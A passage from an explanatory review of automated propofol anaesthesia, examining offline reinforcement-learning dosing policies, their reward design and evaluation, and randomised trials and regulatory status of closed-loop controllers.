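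Cai and colleagues use two defences. The first comes from an existing method, conservative Q-learning, which adds a penalty during training:

penalty = log(sum of e^Q over all doses) − Q of the recorded dose

Suppose the software can choose among three doses. It values the recorded dose and one other at 5, and a dose that nobody gave at 9, which results in a penalty of 4.0. If training lowers the 9 to 5, the penalty falls to 1.1. The software thus learns to give a high value only to doses that the records support.

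The second defence is the policy constraint, which uses two further models trained on the same records. One predicts the patient's next state from the proposed dose. The other infers which dose usually led to that change in state. If the policy proposes 8 mg/kg per hour and the second model infers 5, training penalises the proposal as unusual. The final version compares the models' internal representations instead of the doses, which constrains the policy less. Both models have the least training data on rare doses, which are the ones the constraint is meant to catch.

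The researchers estimated that the policy would achieve a return of 73.1, compared with 59.1 for the anaesthetists. Its average dose was 3.72 mg/kg per hour, 5% less than the anaesthetists' 3.92. Its doses also correlated more strongly with blood pressure (0.245, compared with 0.081 for the anaesthetists).

### What the reward left out

Cai and colleagues gave the policy 19 variables, including age, weight, the current and recent blood pressures and the dose of the opioid sufentanil, but no depth index. The reward was +1 when the mean arterial pressure (MAP) was within 15% of the patient's own average over the whole operation, +0.5 when it was between 15% and 30% away, and −1 when it was further away. The reward did not include a depth index either.

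The average is known only after the operation ends, but the policy received it as an input from the first minute. During a real operation, someone would have to replace it with a guess, and the published results do not show how well the policy would work with one.

The average is also a poor target, as four invented cases show.

| Situation | Average MAP (mmHg) | Current MAP (mmHg) | Pressure reward |
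|---|---|---|---|
| Awake and paralysed, pressure slightly raised | 80 | 90 | +1 |
| Short fall below the usual threshold of 65 | 80 | 60 | +0.5 |
| Low pressure throughout the operation | 58 | 58 | +1 |
| Recovery to a normal pressure after a long low spell | 58 | 80 | −1 |

The first patient gets the full reward because the reward doesn't measure consciousness. ConsCIOUS-1 found patients like this. The third patient's blood pressure has been kept too low by the anaesthetic for so long that the low value has become the target. The fourth patient's blood pressure is finally normal, but the reward scores this as a failure.

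A second term penalises the dose. Cai and colleagues say they wanted lower doses when the pressure was near its target and more freedom when it was far away, but the printed formula does the opposite. It multiplies the dose by the relative distance from the target, so the penalty for a given dose is zero at the target and grows as the pressure moves away from it. That makes sense if the pressure is too low. If it is too high because the patient is waking, the penalty discourages the dose the patient needs. The software may differ from the printed formula.

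The 5% lower average dose is therefore hard to interpret, because it could mean less overdosing or more patients close to waking. Cai and colleagues say the reduction would be clinically meaningful if it kept patients at the right depth of anesthesia, but they had no measure of depth to check this.

A learned policy could give too little propofol to a patient who is bleeding. Blood loss lowers blood pressure, and a policy that responds to blood pressure cuts the dose. An anaesthetist might do the same, but would also consider whether the patient was still unconscious.

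### Why a high predicted return proves little

Cai and colleagues' figure of 73.1 is a prediction, since no patient received the policy's doses. Off-policy evaluation uses records of an old policy to estimate how a new one would have performed. Cai and colleagues used a method called fitted Q-evaluation, which keeps the new policy fixed and trains a new Q function on the records to predict the policy's return.

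Predicting a policy's results from past records works best when the policy gives the same doses that anaesthetists gave, but then there is little to gain from using it. If the policy gives different doses, the prediction rests on situations that the records barely cover, so larger predicted improvements have less support in the data.

The usual alternative is to give more weight to the operations in which clinicians did what the policy would have done. Long operations make this difficult. If the policy and the anaesthetist had an independent 95% chance of agreeing each minute, they would agree throughout only about one in 80,000 operations lasting 220 minutes, the average length of Cai and colleagues' records. Adiyeke and colleagues used this kind of weighting for a policy that doses fluids and vasopressors during surgery. They compressed the weights to keep a few operations from dominating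 the result, which makes the estimate more stable but can also bias it.

Neither method corrects for things the anaesthetist can see but the records leave out, such as blood loss, movement and what the surgeon is about to do. If anaesthetists reduce propofol when a patient starts bleeding, the records show low doses followed by low blood pressure, and the software may wrongly attribute the low pressure to the low dose. The drug titration paradox, described in the first section, is the same kind of error.

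Researchers can check such predictions in simulation by running the policy and seeing what happens. Frost, Vaidya and Harris (2026), in *The impact of temporal resampling on the safety of clinical reinforcement learning*, did this for insulin, using 30 virtual patients with diabetes. They first trained a simulated clinician that adjusted the insulin at irregular intervals of ten minutes to two hours. Then they trained offline policies on the resulting records, either with the original timing or after averaging the data over two or four hours, as medical studies often do.

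All the policies trained on four-hour averages did worse than the simulated clinician, but fitted Q-evaluation on the averaged records predicted returns 1.5 to 3 times as high as the policies achieved. On records with the original timing, its predictions were fairly accurate.

Averaging data over blocks of time can make cause and effect look reversed. If a nurse measures a high glucose level and raises the insulin ten minutes later, both events fall into the same block, and the high level can look like a result of the insulin. In real intensive care records, this happened to more than 70% of such pairs.

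Cai and colleagues used one-minute steps, so this particular distortion should be small. Another result from the insulin study may matter more. Frost and colleagues also split each decision into many short ones, so that an infusion left unchanged for an hour became six choices. Conservative Q-learning, the method on which Cai and colleagues built theirs, then failed to beat the simulated clinician. Anaesthetists in the CONCERT-CL trial changed the propofol target about once every nine minutes, so one-minute records would turn each of their decisions into about nine. This is a reason to test the propofol policy in a simulator, though a result from insulin doesn't prove that the policy would fail.

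### Why agreement with clinicians proves little

Cai and colleagues also compared the policy's doses with the anaesthetists' minute by minute. The average difference was 7.9% for the policy and 78.6% for an algorithm without the offline safeguards. Such a comparison can reveal an absurd policy but can't show that a plausible one is safe.

One reason is that the policy's own doses are never given to the patient during the test. Suppose it always recommends 10% less than the patient needs. In the test, the next minute's blood pressure comes from a patient who received the anaesthetist's full dose, so the shortfalls don't accumulate. In a real operation, the propofol concentration would drift down. The average can also hide a few minutes in which the recommended dose is far too low.

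Similar averages can hide large differences, as a study of intensive care shows. In *On Safer Reinforcement Learning for Sedation and Analgesia in Intensive Care*, Romero-Hernández and Camara (2026) trained two policies on records of 47,144 stays. Both set hourly doses of propofol, opioids and two other kinds of sedative. The first policy's reward depended only on pain. The second's also included a penalty for death up to 30 days after discharge, weighted ten times as heavily as pain.

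Both policies gave doses close to the clinicians' on average. But patients whose doctors had dosed more like the pain-only policy were more likely to die (correlation 0.119), and those whose doctors had dosed more like the second policy were less likely to die (−0.316). The policies differed mainly in patients with many other illnesses, for whom the pain-only policy used more opioid and the second used less opioid and more propofol.

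These correlations do not show that the second policy saves lives. Doctors treat dying patients differently, and a policy trained to avoid death may simply learn to recommend what survivors received. Romero-Hernández and Camara call their findings preliminary. Still, the two policies both looked like normal practice but differed most in the sickest patients, a difference that is barely visible in an average over all patients.

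The same caution applies to Adiyeke and colleagues' finding that kidney injury was rarest in patients whose treatment matched the learned policy. Difficult operations require unusual doses and also cause more kidney injuries, so patients given unusual doses would have more kidney injuries even if the policy's advice had no value.

### A policy for two drugs

Propofol and remifentanil work together, so one policy for both could do better than two separate controllers. Li, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning for Multiple Anesthetics Collaborative Control*, trained one agent, or learned controller, for each drug. Both agents are trained on a single score for the combined doses, so the software has to work out how much each drug contributed to it. The simplest of the seven methods they tried adds the two contributions, while others let the value of one drug's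 dose depend on the other's.

The researchers used records of 550 general and 459 thoracic operations from a public database. They also used these records to build the simulator, a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees. The simulator takes 15 measurements, including the BIS, blood pressure, heart rate and drug concentrations, and predicts nine of them 30 seconds ahead.

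In general surgery, the average patient's median error was 21% under the anaesthetists and 8% under the best policy. In thoracic surgery, the best policy reduced it only from 22% to 19%, and the weakest policies barely reduced it. Among the methods trained in the simulator, the one that did worst in general surgery did best in thoracic surgery.

The comparison was again uneven, because the anaesthetists' results came from real patients and the policies' from simulated ones. The simulator was a random forest, which averages outcomes from its training data and can't predict a value outside their range. If a policy gave a dose far above any in the records, the simulated patient would respond as if the dose were more ordinary. The simulator is therefore least reliable for overdoses, where accuracy matters most in a safety test. The titration paradox may also have biased its predictions.

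Blood pressure is part of the state in this system but not of the reward, which depends only on the BIS:

reward = exp(−(BIS − 50)² / 800)

The reward is 1 at a BIS of 50, 0.88 at 40 and 60, 0.61 at 30 and 70, and 0.32 at 80. It penalizes small errors only lightly, which is an improvement on a plain sum. But the operation with six minutes at 80 still scores 97% of the maximum, higher than the 94% for an operation at a steady 57, which is inside the surgical range throughout. Like the reward in Schamberg and colleagues' study, this one treats readings that are too high and too low alike. Li and colleagues report that blood pressure and heart rate stayed more stable under their policies, but again in the simulator.

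### Can a better reward solve the problem?

The obvious remedy is to include both dangers in the reward. Eghbali, Alhanai and Ghassemi (2021), in *Patient-Specific Sedation Management via Deep Reinforcement Learning*, did this for propofol and fentanyl in intensive care. Their reward favours a MAP between 65 and 85 mmHg and a calm but rousable patient, with a small penalty for each dose. They used a neural network to generate the patients' responses, and they report that the policy was 26% better than clinicians at managing blood pressure and 8% better at managing sedation.

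As printed, the reward is zero unless the patient has moved closer to the target ranges since the previous hour, so it is zero even for a patient who stays within both ranges. The rule was meant to punish bad doses, but zero can be higher than the reward for an improvement. If the MAP rises from 40 to 45 mmHg while sedation stays the same, the reward is negative because 45 is still too low. If it falls from 45 to 40, the reward is zero. A policy that maximised this formula could therefore choose doses that let a patient get worse.

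Eghbali and colleagues also used a discount factor of 0.001, so a reward that comes an hour after the current one counts for a thousandth as much. This removes most of the foresight that people choose reinforcement learning for. All 1,757 patients in their data survived, so the policy had no examples of treatment that ended in death.

Checking a reward against an outcome that matters to patients can reveal such mistakes. Adiyeke and colleagues gave their fluid and vasopressor policy 15 points if the patient had no kidney injury within three days, took away 15 if the patient did, and took away fewer for each spell of low blood pressure. They rejected another version of the reward because operations that scored higher under it had more kidney injury.

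For propofol, that check is much harder, because remembered awareness is far rarer than kidney injury. At the usual rate, Cai and colleagues' 1,293 operations would include one to three patients who remembered being aware, too few to show whether a higher score means a lower risk. A reward for propofol therefore has to use a stand-in such as the BIS, which has the faults described earlier. A policy trained on the BIS of paralysed patients could learn to treat a falsely low reading as success.

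### Keeping the policy on familiar ground

Newer offline methods add explicit limits. Yan, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Offline Guarded Safe Reinforcement Learning for Medical Treatment Optimization Strategies*, point out that conservative Q-learning restricts only the dose. A series of ordinary doses can still bring a patient to a state unlike any in the records. With propofol, a policy might lower the infusion slightly every minute. Each change would look normal, but after half an hour the patient's propofol concentration would be lower than any that anaesthetists use during surgery.

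Yan and colleagues first identify the combinations of state and dose that appear often enough in the records. They then use a model of the patient, learned from the same records, to search for the best policy that rarely leaves these combinations. They also set separate limits on quantities such as blood pressure, which apply even where doctors often exceeded them. They prove that, with enough data, a policy that rarely leaves the common combinations in the model will probably stay within them for a set number of steps.

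The separate limits are essential because hypotension is common in surgical records, so a policy could cause it routinely while staying close to what the records contain. But the method limits only the expected harm, averaged over all patients. If one patient in 50 had a very long spell of low pressure and the other 49 had none, the average could still be acceptable. The safety-preserving control described in the previous section sets a limit for each patient instead.

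Yan and colleagues tested the method on records of patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. They estimate that it would reduce deaths by 78% compared with the clinicians' treatment. Very few intensive care treatments have an effect that large, so the figure is more useful as an example of how optimistic such estimates can be than as a forecast of lives saved.

### Has a learned policy anaesthetised surgical patients?

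Frost and colleagues reviewed 50 studies of offline reinforcement learning in health care, published between 2016 and 2026. Only three tested a policy in a prospective human trial, one each for blood sugar in type 2 diabetes, brain stimulation for Parkinson's disease and incontinence after prostate surgery. Another 45 relied entirely on past records. The review covered only offline methods and was not a search for anaesthetic trials, so it could have missed one.

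In *A Systematic Literature Review of Precision Anesthesia Through Machine Learning*, Zarei and Torgerson (2025) reviewed 26 studies specific to anaesthesia. Most used simulations or past records, and the review describes evidence from prospective randomised trials as limited. Its summary of policy constraint Q-learning is misleading because it says the method rewards keeping the BIS between 40 and 60, whereas Cai and colleagues used no depth index.

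Moore and colleagues' volunteer study therefore remains the most direct evidence that a learned policy can control propofol in people. It provides little evidence about how such a policy would perform during surgery, when the patient is often paralysed, the stimulation changes from minute to minute and blood pressure may already be low.

An engineer could place a learned policy under the same override as a PID controller, because it does not depend on how the dose was chosen. But the override would prevent only the most extreme doses, for the reasons given earlier.

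Schamberg and colleagues suggest testing the policy in animals within standard dose limits, or letting it advise an anaesthetist who makes the final decision. The advisory role is safer, but when the anaesthetist rejects a dose, nobody learns what effect it would have had.

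## What have trials in patients shown?

Closed-loop systems have repeatedly held the depth index closer to its target than anaesthetists did by hand. It is still unknown whether they reduce awareness or dangerously low blood pressure, because the trials were far too small to compare rates of awareness and rarely measured blood pressure in a useful way.

In 2026, Felippe and colleagues published a meta-analysis of 17 randomised trials with 1,898 patients. Eichhorn (2026), in *Summary of "Closed-loop systems for automated hypnotic drug delivery during general anaesthesia"*, reports that automated control increased the time within 10 points of the target index by 17.6%. Patients under automated control spent less time with an index below 40 and about the same time above 60, and staff removed their breathing tubes sooner. Propofol doses and vasopressor use did not differ between the groups.

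Medical Dialogues' *Would You Trust a Computer to Deliver Your Anesthesia?* equates the 17.6% with about 20 minutes of a two-hour operation, so the figure is a share of the whole operation. It gives the reduction in time below 40 as 17.2%. Nearly all of the gain therefore seems to come from patients spending less time too deeply anaesthetised. Anaesthetists have a reason to err towards deeper anaesthesia, since a patient waking is an immediate emergency and excessive depth usually is not.

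The trial of CONCERT-CL, the Chinese machine described earlier, suggests why patients spent less time too deep on the same amount of propofol. The average BIS was 47.6 in both groups, and the average propofol dose was similar, at 5.3 mg/kg per hour with the machine and 5.5 without. But patients' individual BIS averages varied less under automated control, with a standard deviation of 2.6 points instead of 4.0. The machine apparently gave less propofol to patients who would have been too deep and more to those who would have been too light.

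### Why the gain differs between trials

The 17.6% figure is an average of trials with very different results. Puri, Mathew and colleagues (2016) tested the Indian system CLADS at six sites in adults having major operations lasting one to three hours (*A Multicenter Evaluation of a Closed-Loop Anesthesia Delivery System*). Hua, Du and colleagues (2024) tested CONCERT-CL at three Chinese hospitals in children aged 1 to 6 (*Clinical evaluation of bispectral index‐guided closed‐loop infusion of propofol for preschool children*).

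| Trial | Patients | Time in range, automated | Time in range, manual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Puri and colleagues, adults | 242 | 81% | 55% |
| Liu and colleagues (CONCERT-CL), adults | 175 | 84% | 80% |
| Hua and colleagues (CONCERT-CL), children | 119 | 80% | 74% |

The percentage of time spent on target varied by only 4 points among the automated groups, but by 25 among the manual groups. The gain from automation therefore depends mostly on how closely the anaesthetists in the comparison group kept to the target. In the CONCERT-CL trial in adults, the anaesthetists were all experienced and used the same pump and monitor as the automated system. Automation added only 4 percentage points, or about eight minutes of a 200-minute operation.

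That trial randomised 180 patients aged 18 to 65 who were healthy or had mild illness. Liu and colleagues found that patients spent 11.7% of maintenance below 40 with the machine and 14.5% without it, and 4.2% and 5.6% above 60. Patients did better with the machine on both measures, but the differences could be due to chance. The researchers had thought registration unnecessary and registered the trial only when they were about to submit the paper, so the registry can't show whether they chose the main outcome in advance.

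In the children, automation mainly reduced the time spent too lightly anaesthetised. The median share of time above 60 was 5.3% with the machine and 10.1% without it, while the share below 40 was almost the same (9.1% and 9.5%). The anaesthetists in the meta-analysis, by contrast, mainly kept patients too deep. The benefit of a controller thus depends on whether the local anaesthetists tend to keep patients too light or too deep.

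Hua and colleagues suggest that less time in light anaesthesia may help prevent awareness, but they did not measure awareness. The anaesthetists changed the remifentanil dose about half as often under automated control, which Hua and colleagues suggest reflects more stable circulation in the children. The anaesthetists may instead have intervened less because they knew a machine was controlling the propofol. Anaesthesia may also be harder to control in very young children. Hua and colleagues cite a study in which age below 17 months predicted less time in range.

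### Automating the opioid as well

Ngai Liu and colleagues at the Hôpital Foch, near Paris, tested a PID controller called Dual-Loop, which adjusts both propofol and remifentanil from the BIS. HealthDay's *Automated Propofol and Remifentanil Delivery Effective* describes the 2011 trial, which compared 83 patients under automated control with 84 whose anaesthetists adjusted TCI pumps. The automated group spent more time with a BIS between 40 and 60, less time above or below that range, and less time in burst suppression. Staff also removed these patients' breathing tubes sooner.

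The automated group received more remifentanil, which makes it harder to attribute the steadier index to the controller alone. Remifentanil is an opioid and weakens the response to surgery, so the index jumps less and any controller has less to correct. Anaesthetists adjusting propofol by hand might also have kept the index steadier if they had given more remifentanil.

According to Becker's ASC's *Closed loop system improves adjustment of anesthesia levels*, the trial randomised 196 patients, so 29 of them (15%) are missing from the comparison. Their absence could bias the result if automated control had failed in some of them. The hospital and several of the researchers held a patent on the controller.

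A more recent Japanese system adds rocuronium, a muscle relaxant. In *Anesthesia Management via an Automated Control System for Propofol, Remifentanil, and Rocuronium*, Nagata and colleagues (2023) randomised 120 patients. Sedation, pain relief and muscle relaxation were all adequate for 87% of the time with the machine and 65% without it. This is a stricter test than the depth index alone because all three must be adequate at once. However, the system controls the drugs using the BIS and a nerve stimulator, so it assesses pain relief only indirectly.

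In the same trial, adverse events occurred in 54 of 60 patients in the automated group and all 60 in the manual group. Nearly every patient had one, so the definition must have included minor events, and the totals don't show whether the machine prevented any serious ones.

### Systems tested without a manual group

Several groups have used their controllers on a series of patients without comparing the controllers' performance with that of anaesthetists. Schiavo, Paltenghi and colleagues (2024), in *Clinical Performance of a Bispectral Index Controlled Closed-Loop Administration System*, describe 139 adults who had plastic surgery in Brescia, Italy. Their system, ACTIVA, is a PID controller that gives propofol and remifentanil in a fixed ratio and increases both infusions if the BIS rises.

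They compare their results with published figures for Dual-Loop and for the Vancouver group's system, iControl-RP. West and colleagues tested iControl-RP in 2018 in 127 patients, all of whom received automated propofol. The figures below are medians, and those for iControl-RP come from the 75 patients who also received automated remifentanil.

| | ACTIVA | Dual-Loop | iControl-RP |
|---|---|---|---|
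| Induction time (min) | 1.7 | 4.7 | 4.1 |
| Propofol for induction (mg/kg) | 1.9 | 1.1 | 1.6 |
| Time between 40 and 60 | 79% | 85% | 88% |
| Time below 40 | 16% | 12% | 8% |
| Median absolute performance error | 12% | 10.5% | 7% |

Schiavo and colleagues' claim that ACTIVA compares favourably with the other two systems holds for induction time but not for maintenance, when it had the least time in range, the most time below 40 and the largest error. The typical patient's index was 5 points below the target of 50. The fast induction could also be a disadvantage, because it used the most propofol in the shortest time, and rapid dosing may be what makes blood pressure fall. The team reports no severe adverse events, but its patients were having planned plastic surgery, which is a fairly easy test.

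iControl-RP has the best figures for maintenance, but part of its advantage may come from the monitor. It uses the WAVcns index instead of the BIS, and the two can give different readings for the same patient. The operations and the patients differed as well, so the table can't show which controller is best.

*Influence of Remifentanil on the Control Performance* (Neckebroek, Boldingh and colleagues, 2020) describes induction in more detail, in a Belgian series of 163 patients. The controller kept re-estimating each patient's sensitivity to propofol from the BIS. The patients had an average age of 42, and 152 were women. One anaesthetist, who was also the lead researcher, looked after all of them.

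The index stayed within 10 points of the target for 82% of the time, close to the figures for the automated groups in the randomised trials. During induction, patients reached the target, which averaged 44, after about three and a half minutes. The index then kept falling to an average low of 31 and took at least another three minutes to return. Because 31 is an average, many patients went deeper still. The controller adapts to each patient, but it overshot at induction, when it had little data to adapt to.

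In this study, the amount of remifentanil made little difference to control above 2.8 nanograms per millilitre. At lower concentrations the index was further below its target, with a gap of about 15% at the lowest concentrations compared with 7% overall, though few patients had so little of the drug. Neckebroek and colleagues suggest that the controller may be less able to prevent patients from rousing when they have little opioid. However, the average error was towards deeper anaesthesia, perhaps because the controller responded to each surge in the index with extra propofol that outlasted the stimulus.

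The anaesthetist could press a button to give an extra 30 mg of propofol if the patient seemed unstable. The typical patient was under closed-loop control for 100% of the operation, but the controller stayed on when the button was pressed, so this figure doesn't measure how often the anaesthetist had to intervene. The number of extra doses would be more useful for assessing safety.

### Predictive control in intensive care

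Researchers have tested model predictive control much less in patients than in simulations. *A comparison of propofol-to-BIS post-operative intensive care sedation* (Neckebroek, Ionescu and colleagues, 2018) reports a pilot study of it in patients sedated for about six hours after heart bypass surgery. Fourteen patients had a predictive controller, ten had the adaptive controller from the Belgian series, and ten had a TCI pump that clinicians adjusted by hand. The team excluded two more patients who had the predictive controller after a data-recording fault. The study was not randomised.

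In these few patients, the median time in range was 68% with both predictive control and manual control by clinicians, and 75% with the adaptive controller. The adaptive controller may have done slightly better partly because the predictive controller's model used the same average sensitivity for every patient, but the difference could be due to chance.

The researchers conclude that both machines gave tighter control than clinicians did, but much of the difference they report comes from how they calculated the error. The median absolute error was 8% with predictive control, 9% with the adaptive controller and 16% with manual control, yet the median BIS was nearly the same in all three groups, at 42 or 43. The researchers measured error in the automated groups from the actual targets, typically 44 or 45. They measured it in the manual group from 50, although those clinicians only had to keep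 the BIS between 40 and 60. A BIS of 43 is an error of −4% if the target is 45 and −14% if it is 50, and the manual group's median signed error was −14%.

Predictive control was active 93% of the time on average, which left about 24 minutes per patient without it. The adaptive controller was active 99% of the time. Patients under predictive control also received increasing amounts of remifentanil in the last few hours, and Neckebroek and colleagues say this may mean the controller was less robust.

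### Judging a controller by its own signal

Nearly all of these results measure how well the controller kept the monitor's reading on target. As described earlier, a controller can hold a false reading at 50 while the patient is too lightly anesthetized, and a trial would count this as a success.

Time in range favours whichever side follows the monitor more closely, even when the reading is false. Suppose the BIS falls to 35 soon after a large dose of muscle relaxant. The machine reduces the propofol, but an anaesthetist who suspects that the relaxant has lowered the reading leaves the dose unchanged. The anaesthetist then scores worse for a decision that may have kept the patient unconscious.

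Excluding patients can hide the same problem. The CONCERT-CL trial excluded a handful of patients after randomisation, for reasons that included interference with the BIS signal. The effect on the results was small because so few were excluded. But a controller that relies on the BIS is most likely to fail in patients with this interference, so a safety trial should keep them in the analysis.

The staff also knew which patients had the machine. This is hard to hide from the anaesthetist, and it could change the result in either direction. Anaesthetists competing with a machine might adjust the dose more often than usual, or they might see no reason to aim for a reading of exactly 45 when anything from 40 to 60 is acceptable. In the children's trial, they changed the propofol target about 5 times an hour, even less often than in the adult trial.

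Spataru, Eiben and Pluddemann (2024), in *Performance of closed-loop systems for intravenous drug administration*, reviewed 32 randomised trials of automated delivery of propofol, vasopressors, insulin and other drugs. They judged that most of the trials had a moderate or high risk of bias and that the evidence for most outcomes was of low or very low certainty. The result for time in range is still fairly convincing because the effect appears in different countries and with different controllers. The evidence that a steadier index makes patients safer is weaker.

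Some researchers argue that automation improves safety by giving anaesthetists time for other tasks. Hua and colleagues cite a study by Dussaussoy and colleagues in which anaesthetists looked at the monitors and the infusion system less often when a machine controlled the propofol. They could use the time saved to watch the surgery or the patient's circulation. But they might also take longer to notice a disconnected infusion line, which the machine can't fix. To find out which effect matters more, researchers would have to measure how quickly staff detect problems.

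### Waking up and thinking clearly afterwards

Recovery is a better test than time in range because it does not depend on the monitor's reading. In Felippe and colleagues' meta-analysis, staff removed the breathing tube 1.7 minutes earlier after automated anaesthesia. Spataru and colleagues found that automated propofol shortened recovery by 1.3 minutes (confidence interval 0.4 to 2.1). The effect is probably real, but a minute or two matters little to a patient. Staff also knew which group each patient was in, which may have influenced when they removed the tube.

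Neither CONCERT-CL trial found a clear difference in how soon the breathing tube was removed. In adults, it was removed after 8.9 minutes with automated delivery and 9.2 minutes without it. In children, it was removed after 20.8 minutes with automated delivery and 19.9 minutes without it.

Deep anaesthesia might also affect thinking and memory after surgery, especially in older patients. In *Anesthetic Management Using Multiple Closed-loop Systems and Delayed Neurocognitive Recovery*, Joosten, Rinehart and colleagues tested whether automation could help in about 90 patients aged 60 or over. One group had three independent controllers running at once, for the depth of anaesthesia, blood flow from the heart and the ventilator, while the other had manual care.

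A week after surgery, the median score on a 30-point cognitive test had fallen by one point in the manual group and had not changed in the automated group. The difference was only just statistically significant. Patients in the automated group spent less time with a BIS below 40, but they also received different amounts of fluid and different ventilation. The controller for propofol, fluid or ventilation could have produced the benefit, so the trial is weak evidence about automated propofol on its own. It is still one of the few trials to measure an outcome that patients would notice.

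### Did blood pressure fall less?

Medical Dialogues takes the similar use of propofol and vasopressors in the meta-analysis as a sign that blood pressure remained stable. But vasopressor use measures how staff treat low blood pressure, so it can be misleading. Suppose two patients' MAP falls to 58 mmHg after induction. One anaesthetist gives a vasopressor immediately, and the pressure recovers within a minute. The other waits for surgery to raise it, which takes ten minutes. Only the first patient counts as having received a vasopressor, although the second had low pressure for much longer.

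The numbers of patients are also too small to rule out a substantial difference. In the adult CONCERT-CL trial, staff had to adjust the blood pressure of 30 of 89 patients during automated maintenance and 34 of 86 during manual maintenance. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from 20 percentage points lower with automation to about 8 points higher. During induction, 15% of the automated group and 19% of the manual group received drugs to correct their circulation, but a similar result was likely because an anaesthetist chose the first propofol target in both groups.

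*Hemodynamic stability of closed loop anesthesia systems*, a review of 20 studies with 1,402 patients, reports that mean arterial pressure was under control 88.2% of the time with automated systems and 85.1% with manual control. That is a gain of less than four minutes in a two-hour operation. The studies used very different measures, and the time when pressure was not under control can include high pressure as well as low.

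The clearest measurement of hypotension comes from the Belgian series, in which staff measured blood pressure every minute. The median patient had a MAP below 65 for 7% of the operation, and a quarter of patients did for more than 17%, or about 6 and 14 minutes of an average 84-minute operation. Neckebroek and colleagues consider the patients' circulation acceptably stable. The series shows that a controller can keep the index near its target for most of an operation while blood pressure is low for a good part of it. There was no group given propofol manually, so we can't tell whether the controller made hypotension more or less common.

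These patients were also at relatively low risk, with nobody over 65. Both CONCERT-CL trials excluded patients with serious illness. The intensive care pilot enrolled sicker patients, and the median MAP was between 71 and 76 mmHg in all three groups. But it excluded patients with heavy bleeding, a weak heart, or a MAP below 60 mmHg for more than two hours, and propofol is most likely to cause a dangerous fall in blood pressure in such patients.

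Heart surgery is a more demanding test. *Robotic Anesthesia* describes a trial of CLADS in open-heart surgery, with 22 patients in each group. The automated group received less propofol during induction, overshot the target less and had less hypotension. This fits the idea that a gentler induction protects blood pressure, but the trial was small, and CLADS might have less effect where anaesthetists already induce slowly. Hua and colleagues cite a trial of 40 children having heart surgery, in which blood pressure and heart rate were similarly stable in both groups. The automated group needed less propofol and less phenylephrine, a vasopressor.

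Controllers that measure blood pressure can improve it considerably. Spataru and colleagues found that automated noradrenaline delivery reduced the percentage of time spent outside the blood pressure target by 14.9 percentage points.

Hypotension after induction is common (29% in Saugel and colleagues' young patients), so a trial could test whether automated delivery reduces it without being very large. Detecting a reduction from 30% to 20% would take about 290 patients per group, not much more than twice the size of Puri and colleagues' trial. The main obstacle is therefore that researchers have chosen the depth index as their main outcome.

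### How large would a trial of awareness have to be?

Medical Dialogues also says that automation did not increase the risk of awareness, citing the finding that patients did not spend more time with a BIS above 60. This is mildly reassuring, but a BIS below 60 does not rule out awareness. Only counting the patients who were aware would answer the question, and awareness with recall is too rare for the existing trials to compare.

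Suppose that none of the roughly 950 closed-loop patients in the meta-analysis had remembered being awake. If the true risk is p for each patient, the probability of seeing no cases is (1 − p)^950. The highest risk still compatible with that result, at the usual 95% level, is the one that makes this probability 5%:

(1 − p)^950 = 0.05, so p ≈ 3 / 950 ≈ 1 in 317

Even if none of 950 patients were aware during surgery, the true rate of awareness could therefore be more than three per 1,000, compared with the usual one or two. Seeing no cases would be unsurprising even at the usual rate, since the chance would be 39% if the true rate were one per 1,000 and 15% if it were two.

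To compare two groups, researchers use a standard formula for the number of patients needed in each:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the rates in the two groups. The 1.96 sets a 5% risk of finding a difference when none exists, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real one. If one case occurs per 1,000 patients under manual control and two under automated control, n is about 23,500 per group. The trial would need 47,000 patients, about 25 times as many as in all 17 trials in the meta-analysis combined.

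Proving a benefit could be even harder. If automation halved the rate from one per 1,000 to one per 2,000, a trial would need about 47,000 patients in each group, because both groups would have so few cases.

| What the trial should detect | Rates compared | Patients per group |
|---|---|---|
| Automation halves awareness | 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 2,000 | 47,000 |
| Automation doubles awareness | 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 500 | 23,500 |
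| Automation doubles awareness in high-risk patients | 1 in 100 and 1 in 50 | 2,300 |
| Automation halves responses to command | 11% and 5.5% | 390 |

Pooling many small trials does not easily solve the problem. In the Cochrane review of BIS monitoring described earlier, only five of the 27 trials that looked for awareness reported any cases. The pooled trials would also have to look for awareness in the same way.

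A trial that enrolled only patients at high risk of waking during surgery would need about a tenth as many patients. B-Aware, a trial of BIS monitoring, did this and needed fewer than 2,500. But most closed-loop trials have enrolled patients at low or moderate risk, partly for safety. A team would need good evidence from these patients before using automated delivery on those most likely to wake.

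The last row of the table is for a trial using the isolated forearm technique. A trial of fewer than 800 young adults could detect whether a machine halved the 11% response rate seen in ConsCIOUS-2. The result would apply only to the minutes around intubation, and the controller would have to manage induction, unlike in CONCERT-CL. But the trial would test whether patients were conscious without relying on the signal that the controller uses.

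## What must a system show before use, and who watches it?

No trial of closed-loop propofol systems has been large enough to compare rates of awareness, so regulators look at how well a system keeps its measured signal on target, what it does when a part fails, and whether a clinician can take over in time. The last is the hardest to test, because a clinician who has watched the system work well for an hour may not be ready to take over.

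### Where hospitals can use automated propofol

The clearest case is Japan. In August 2022 a health ministry committee concluded that the country should approve Nihon Kohden's software, the three-drug system that Nagata and colleagues tested. The conclusion appears in the *Report on the Deliberation Results* (2022) from the PMDA, the agency that reviews medical devices in Japan.

The French company MedSteer makes EasyTIVA, which uses rules based on expert practice to adjust propofol and remifentanil according to the BIS. *Assessing a Foreign Closed Loop Control Anesthesia System for US Military Care* (2023) distinguishes a research prototype from a "clinically deployed" version, so hospitals had apparently begun to use EasyTIVA by then.

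In India, Clarity Medical has combined the parts of CLADS into a single unit. TrialX's *Performance Analysis of Hermetic Closed-loop Anesthesia Delivery System* describes the new version as available, and a hospital is comparing it with the old one in a randomised pilot trial. Chinese hospitals have tested CONCERT-CL. Trials alone do not show that either machine is approved for routine use, because a hospital can test a system that its maker has no licence to sell.

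American anaesthetists have no TCI pumps and apparently no closed-loop propofol system for surgery, but they can buy a machine that automatically controls anaesthetic gas. GE introduced this "end-tidal control" in Europe in 2010, and the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved it in 2022, according to *Closed loop control of end tidal anesthetic concentration*. HospiMedica's *First Ever FDA Approved Software Automates Anesthesia Delivery During Surgery* reports that the approval drew on an American trial with over 200 patients.

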